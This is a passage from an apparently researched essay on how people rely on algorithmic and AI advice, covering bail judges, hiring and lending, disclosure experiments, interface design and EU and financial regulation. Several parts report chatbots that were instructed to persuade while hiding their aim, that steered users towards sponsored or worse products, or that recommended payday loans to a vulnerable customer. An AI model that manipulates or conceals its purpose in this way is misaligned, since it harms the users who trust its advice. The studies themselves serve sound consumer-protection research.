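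In the real trial, the advice did not significantly change the rate of mistakes, nor did it change the judge's decisions much. Decisions agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 76% when the judge had.

Following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to worse results than the judge's decisions. The algorithm recommended cash bail more often, including for many people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

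This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges should have followed the algorithm more. However, the two courts used different tools, and recommendations depend on how much risk a county will tolerate. Dane County's formula turned the scores into fairly cautious recommendations. The comparison treats needless cash bail and misconduct after a signature bond as equally bad, so it penalises a cautious formula. A county that considers misconduct much worse than needless bail might rank the algorithm higher.

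Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence doesn't show judges relying on them too much. That seems fair on average. But a judge who ignores the algorithm in many easy cases could still defer to it in the few where it is badly wrong, and an overall rate of agreement wouldn't reveal this.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

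Loan officers and bail judges cannot easily tell an unfair recommendation from a fair one by looking at a single case. If loan software marks women down, each rejected woman's application may still contain a weakness that seems to explain the result. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many similar applications from men and women.

The European Commission tested whether professionals notice when an AI's advice is discriminatory. Its Competence Centre on Behavioural Insights describes the study in *Behavioural insights for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Some got advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

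Human review therefore didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI, which is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight to catch unfair decisions. With the fair AI, decisions were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them.

The rates may have been equal because participants had no way to tell the two systems apart. They don't show that participants accepted every recommendation or didn't care about fairness. But in interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that motives mattered too. The researchers concluded that professionals need guidance on when to override an AI. A loan officer who suspects that a recommendation is unfair has to weigh that suspicion against what her employer will think if she rejects the recommendation.

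### When a mistake costs more because the machine advised against it

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled the pressure to follow a computer's advice. A judge who releases a defendant against that advice may face an inquiry if the defendant commits a crime. If the computer had recommended release, the same crime would have milder consequences for her. The pressure may also be psychological. If she treats the recommendation as her reference point, a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss, and loss aversion makes it weigh more.

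Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant does 10 units of harm, and releasing one who commits misconduct does 30. The judge should release someone when the expected harm from release is no greater than the expected harm from jail:

risk × 30 ≤ (1 − risk) × 10

Releasing the defendant does less harm than jailing him up to a risk of 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Suppose the computer recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra 20 units of personal trouble if she releases him and he misbehaves. Her limit falls to 10/(10 + 30 + 20), or about 17%. Even if her estimate of the risk is accurate, she will now jail people with risks between 17% and 25%, although releasing them would do less harm.

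The computer's advice can then be worse than none. Take 100 defendants whom she would judge, on her own, to have a 20% risk each. She would release them all, at an expected harm of 100 × 0.2 × 30 = 600. A rather weak algorithm recommends jail for 50 of them, whose risk is really 22%, and release for the other 50, whose risk is 18%. Both figures are below 25%, so releasing everyone is still the best choice. But for each defendant in the group with a jail recommendation, she compares the following:

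| Decision | Expected harm | Expected cost as she feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.22 × 30 = 6.6 | 0.22 × 50 = 11 |
| Jail | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 | 0.78 × 10 = 7.8 |

She jails these 50 and releases the rest. The total expected harm is 50 × 7.8 + 50 × 0.18 × 30 = 660, which is 60 more than without the algorithm, even though the algorithm gave her true information about the defendants and she understood it correctly.

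Better training in probability might help the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, but it wouldn't help this judge. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend the safe option less often, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, since she would then have no advice to defy.

There is some evidence of this effect in real courts. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. In the example, if a recommendation to release cut the judge's loss from a mistaken release from 30 to 20, she would release people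 with risks of up to 33% instead of 25%.

Albright's result shows that this kind of influence can also favour defendants. Whether it is harmful depends on how readily judges jailed people before. If fear of blame had led them to jail people who should have gone free, a recommendation that shields them from blame could improve their decisions.

Elections are another test, because they make a judge's mistakes more damaging to her career. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges may also be harsher before an election whatever the computer recommends, so the result doesn't prove the model right. But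 it casts doubt on the hope that public scrutiny makes judges use algorithms well.

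## Protecting users through disclosure, interface design and law

An election puts pressure on the judge who receives the advice, but most proposals for protecting people from bad advice apply to the adviser's owner. They would require the owner to tell users more, change how the advice appears on screen, or stop giving certain kinds of advice.

### Four things an owner can disclose

A shop could tell its customers that its chatbot is an AI, how often the chatbot's recommendations are right, that the shop earns more on some products than on others, or that it has instructed the chatbot to sell the £45 kettle. These are all called transparency, but they help customers in different ways. Learning that the chatbot is an AI helps a customer only if she had taken it for a person and would have treated a person's advice differently. An accuracy rate helps her decide how much weight to give the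 advice on average. Knowing that the shop earns more on some products gives her a reason to be suspicious of the recommendations, and if she also knows about the instruction, she can direct that suspicion at the £45 kettle.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which first appeared in 2024, is an early test of disclosing an AI's accuracy. Participants read transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was honest. A random guess would be right a third of the time. They could then switch to an AI's answer. When the AI was right 20% of the time and participants didn't know this, they switched on 22% of the transcripts and their accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. Participants who knew the figure switched on 14%, and their accuracy didn't fall. An AI that was right 60% of the time raised accuracy by about 10 points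 whether or not participants knew its accuracy. People already expected an AI to be right about 60% of the time, so disclosure corrected their expectations only when the AI was worse than that.

The protection was less impressive than it sounds. The two groups with the poor adviser ended with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%, because the group that knew the adviser's accuracy had started out less accurate. Oddly, people who knew the AI was wrong four times in five still switched to its answers so often, even though on average they were far more than 20% confident in their own guesses.

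An accuracy rate is hard to state for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Its accuracy on tax is a poor guide to its accuracy on pensions, and nobody can calculate a rate for its advice on family quarrels.

### Labelling the AI and revealing its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six turns, and rated it again. The chatbot was told to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group got no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and a banner during it. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the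 instruction to hide its aim.

People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the label plus the purpose and instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing from it, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group, with or without a label, said they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% falsely remembered one.

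Participants who read the instructions mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't get angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who got no disclosure. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

The card revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The order to conceal may account for much of the card's effect, because it makes any campaign look bad, and an honest company would have no such order to reveal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also picked issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before. People may pay less attention to such cards after seeing many of them.

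Making a chatbot less persuasive doesn't always help the user. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, the chatbot helped investors when it promoted the better fund and harmed them when it promoted the worse one. If disclosing its purpose halved both effects, the chatbot would still have to promote the better fund about 55% of the time to help investors overall. Disclosure would reduce the harm from a chatbot below that threshold, but also the benefit from one above it.

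### Why disclosing who profits has done less

Telling people who profits from their choices has had weaker effects so far. Investors in the fund experiment chose no differently when they knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice, and a warning combined with "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to which books people chose. Neither experiment was designed to explain this, but both differ from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's in ways that suggest some reasons.

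The investors didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. That can't be the whole explanation, because the readers did know which books the company was promoting. Another reason may be that the readers, choosing among 5,495 books, had no earlier choice to keep if they distrusted the chatbot. Participants in the policy experiment had rated the policy minutes earlier and could keep that rating. The label showed readers which books were sponsored, but not what was good about the books the chatbot described so flatly. If this is right, a label should work better beside a neutral comparison of the alternatives, such as the tables that users can ask for.

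Disclosure also adds little when people already know what it reveals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored posts that supports this. Most people already know, for example, that a shop wants to sell them something.

### Checking a stated purpose

A company could give its customers a false statement of purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these statements should be binding and open to audit. A chatbot's written instructions are fairly easy to audit, because an inspector with access to them can compare them with the statement. But a company can also favour a product by training the model on flattering descriptions of it, or by making the chatbot search the company's own range first, and the instructions might not mention either. A vague statement, such as "here to help you find something you'll love", could also pass an audit without helping customers.

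Inspectors could also pose as customers and ask questions to which one possible answer is a dominated option. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini neutrally, it picked the better fund for 99% of contributions. If a bank's chatbot ran on a similar model and kept recommending the worse fund, inspectors would have reason to ask the bank why. This test can detect steering whatever its cause, but only towards clearly worse products. It would miss steering towards a sponsor's product that is one reasonable choice among several, as such products often are.

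The EU already has some of the necessary powers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It lets the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and to keep relevant documents. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

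EU law has no general requirement to state a chatbot's purpose. The EU's rules on political advertising, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest as a model, require advertisements to carry the sponsor's name but don't cover chatbots.

### Making people think first

Designers can also change when users see the advice without changing the advice itself. One way is to ask users for their own answer first. They then can't anchor on the advice, and any disagreement is a sign that they should look again. Another is to make users wait for the advice, so that accepting it no longer saves time. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in a 2021 experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises the result as less over-reliance in return for more effort.

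People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may be more likely to reject it when it is right. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged hotel reviews before seeing any advice, then kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Everyone in the experiment answered first, so it can't show whether doing so made them less willing to change their minds. Answering first seems most useful where the person's own judgement adds information, as when a radiologist examines a mammogram before seeing the AI's result.

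A pause helps only people who can use it. For example, a ten-second pause won't help a shopkeeper who doesn't know the tax rules.

### Explanations and split advice

Designers can also show more of the AI's reasoning, in the hope that users will spot its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or valuing used cars. Each judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw split advice, meaning the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Some got written explanations, and some got both.

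| What participants saw | Appropriate reliance (right decisions) | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With split advice | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With split advice and explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

People with the fullest display did best because they followed the AI more often, not because they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Compared with people who saw only the verdict, they followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often, which raised their score by 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points. They also overrode wrong advice 8.4 percentage points less often, which lowered it by 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 points. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest display would make their decisions worse. Even the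 best group would have scored higher by accepting every verdict, which would have given them 75%.

The split advice affected people only when the two separate verdicts agreed. Participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. With a real system, agreement may well be informative, and trusting it would then make sense. It is more worrying that disagreement hardly changed what people did, because it ought to prompt a closer look. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

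Split advice alone had no statistically significant effect on appropriate reliance, with an average gain of 2.2 points. Participants also had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car, yet they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. This is a reason not to expect much from enforced pauses alone, although the experiment didn't test their effect, since everyone had to wait.

### Confidence displays and declining to answer

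If each answer comes with a confidence figure, users can decide which answers to rely on. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the 60 questions where it is confident and on 45% of the 40 where it isn't. It gets 57 + 18 = 75 of the 100 questions right. A user who is right 60% of the time on her own, and who follows the AI only when it is confident, gets 57 + 24 = 81. If she knew only that the AI was 75% accurate overall, her best option would be to follow it every time. Confidence figures mislead users when they don't match the AI's real accuracy, because high figures raise trust even when they are wrong.

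An AI can also abstain, giving no advice when it is unsure. If the AI in the example declined the 40 doubtful questions, the user would again get 81 right. If it declined 40 questions at random, she would get 45 + 24 = 69, which is worse than following it on everything.

Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions,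 where both groups got it.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53.3% of the advice after the AI had abstained, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Everyone else accepted 68.1% after an abstention and 73.4% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first choice was poor and the AI always advised, their acceptance of its advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. Acceptance did not change much in the group whose AI sometimes abstained, and experts in that group also found the decisions less demanding. Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower demand explains the result, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

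The experiment can't show whether abstention protects people from wrong advice, because the AI never gave wrong advice. It also withheld advice at random, regardless of the instructions. In practice, abstention would disadvantage people who depend on the advice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how closely the AI's uncertainty matches its errors.

### Several advisers

A second opinion might catch an error in the first. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five AIs, the figure is 83.7%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and their agreement gives users false reassurance.

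Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Participants made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people would want a second date. With three AIs, they got 73.7% of the incomes right, compared with 70.6% with one. Their dating predictions were also better with three AIs than with one, but their reoffending predictions were not detectably better. With five AIs, participants did not do detectably better than with one on any task.

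In the income task with three AIs, participants who disagreed with the panel switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% of the time when it was split. Participants whose own answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three AIs agreed on the wrong answer, and 60% of the time when only two did. When a panel of five split three to two, people became less confident but no more accurate. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because such panels were right more often, but a company could manufacture agreement cheaply by running several copies of one model.

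The researchers also gave the AIs human names and faces in a test with another 88 people, which made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Many interface experiments aim instead to make people accept algorithms more readily. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting had the largest effect, at 0.55. One approach they consider promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This could help people who reject good advice, but it could just as easily persuade them to accept a bad algorithm.

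### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act directly concern automated advice. The European Union's July amendment postponed one of them, so they now apply from different dates.

| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| 50 | People must know when they are interacting with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
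| 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

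Most of the steering in the experiments would probably fall outside this ban. A groundless story about kettle fires is manipulative, but overpaying by £15 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The fund chatbot could promote the worse fund by truthfully citing its lower fee, and the loss was about 2%. Akbulut and colleagues also found that a model given a goal and told not to deceive often influenced people as much as one told to manipulate them, so banning certain techniques would leave much of the influence in place. The ban is more likely to cover the payday loans that Wu and colleagues' models recommended to a customer in serious financial trouble, because the harm could be large and the customer was vulnerable.

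Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The aims include avoiding over-reliance and letting people adjust their trust, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results cast doubt on whether disclosure achieves these aims for ordinary chatbots. A label could even increase reliance, since Logg and colleagues' participants gave the same estimate more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

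The article makes an exception when the AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. That exception might well have covered the chatbot in the policy experiment, where nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI. A label is more useful where people can't easily tell, as with a realistic voice on the phone.

Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This is the closest the rules come to a disclosure of purpose, though someone who knows whom an agent is acting for may still not know what it has been instructed to achieve. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

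The duty also covers only some kinds of automated advice. The European Commission excludes recommender systems and decision-support systems whose output the user can see but not interact with. An online shop's list of suggested products and a risk score shown to a judge therefore seem to fall outside the duty, although both can influence a decision as much as a conversation can.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. This protects people only if overseers can also recognise bad advice. In the Commission's oversight experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of their decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so their overrides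 were harmful about twice as often as they were helpful.

Other measures have more supporting evidence. Paying people for accuracy while giving them feedback made them better at rejecting wrong advice, and the Swedish screening programme got good results by changing who read which mammograms. Article 14 does not prevent providers from building such measures into a system, but a warning about automation bias would be cheaper.

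The article will also take years to have its full effect. It will cover systems on the market before the dates in the table only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary shopping or investment advice.

The July amendment also softened a duty on training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Training is an uncertain safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in one experiment that Sánchez cites.

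### Duties on financial advice

Financial regulators had rules about self-interested advice long before chatbots. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that recommends an investment must first ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals, tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses. It may recommend only what suits the client, and it remains responsible even if it collects this information through software. The UK kept much of this law after leaving the EU, and in 2023 it added a Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. In the US, investment advisers, including robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Since 2020, American brokers have also had to act in ordinary customers' best interest when they recommend an investment.

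The duty to recommend suitable investments works only if clients describe themselves reliably and the advice takes all their answers into account. But Bakshi and colleagues found that people's answers about risk are unstable, and the models that Ross and Lo tested gave most weight to the answer about risk. A firm could therefore ask every question the law requires and still base the portfolio mostly on one unreliable answer.

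The three systems differ more on commissions. The UK has banned product providers from paying commission for most new retail investment advice since the end of 2012, while the EU bars advisers from keeping such payments if they call themselves independent. American law relies more on advisers disclosing their conflicts of interest. The fund experiment supports removing the incentive, because knowing about the bank's bonus gave investors no detectable protection. A ban doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads a disclosure. But it may leave small savers who can't or won't pay a fee without advice, and a bank that recommends its own funds can profit without any commission.

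The UK's Consumer Duty also depends less on how customers react to information, because it concerns the results they get. A regulator could ask a bank how many of its chatbot's users invested in a fund that was worse for them than another the bank sold.

These duties apply to firms that give regulated advice, and it is often unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot gives such advice. Explaining what an index fund is would not normally count as regulated advice. A chatbot that takes in a user's income, savings and debts and then recommends a fund to her does much of what a regulated adviser does. She may not realise that, if the advice is bad, she has less protection than a regulated adviser's client would.

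### Consumer protection

General consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading customers. The main laws are the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and the US Federal Trade Commission Act. They apply to a shop that falsely claims to have only two kettles left, even if a chatbot wrote the claim.

The EU and UK laws also prohibit misleading omissions, such as leaving out important information or hiding a commercial purpose. This prohibition could apply to some of what Wu and colleagues observed, since the models often failed to disclose the sponsorship and sometimes left out the sponsored flight's price.

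These laws are harder to apply to a chatbot that gives the required facts about every product but describes the sponsor's with more enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots promoted books mostly in this way and rarely made anything up. The general test in EU law is whether a practice would mislead an average consumer, meaning one who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Only 22% of the people who used the openly persuasive book chatbot reported any bias. If a court assumes that the average consumer is more observant than these users were, it could allow advice whose bias most real customers don't notice.
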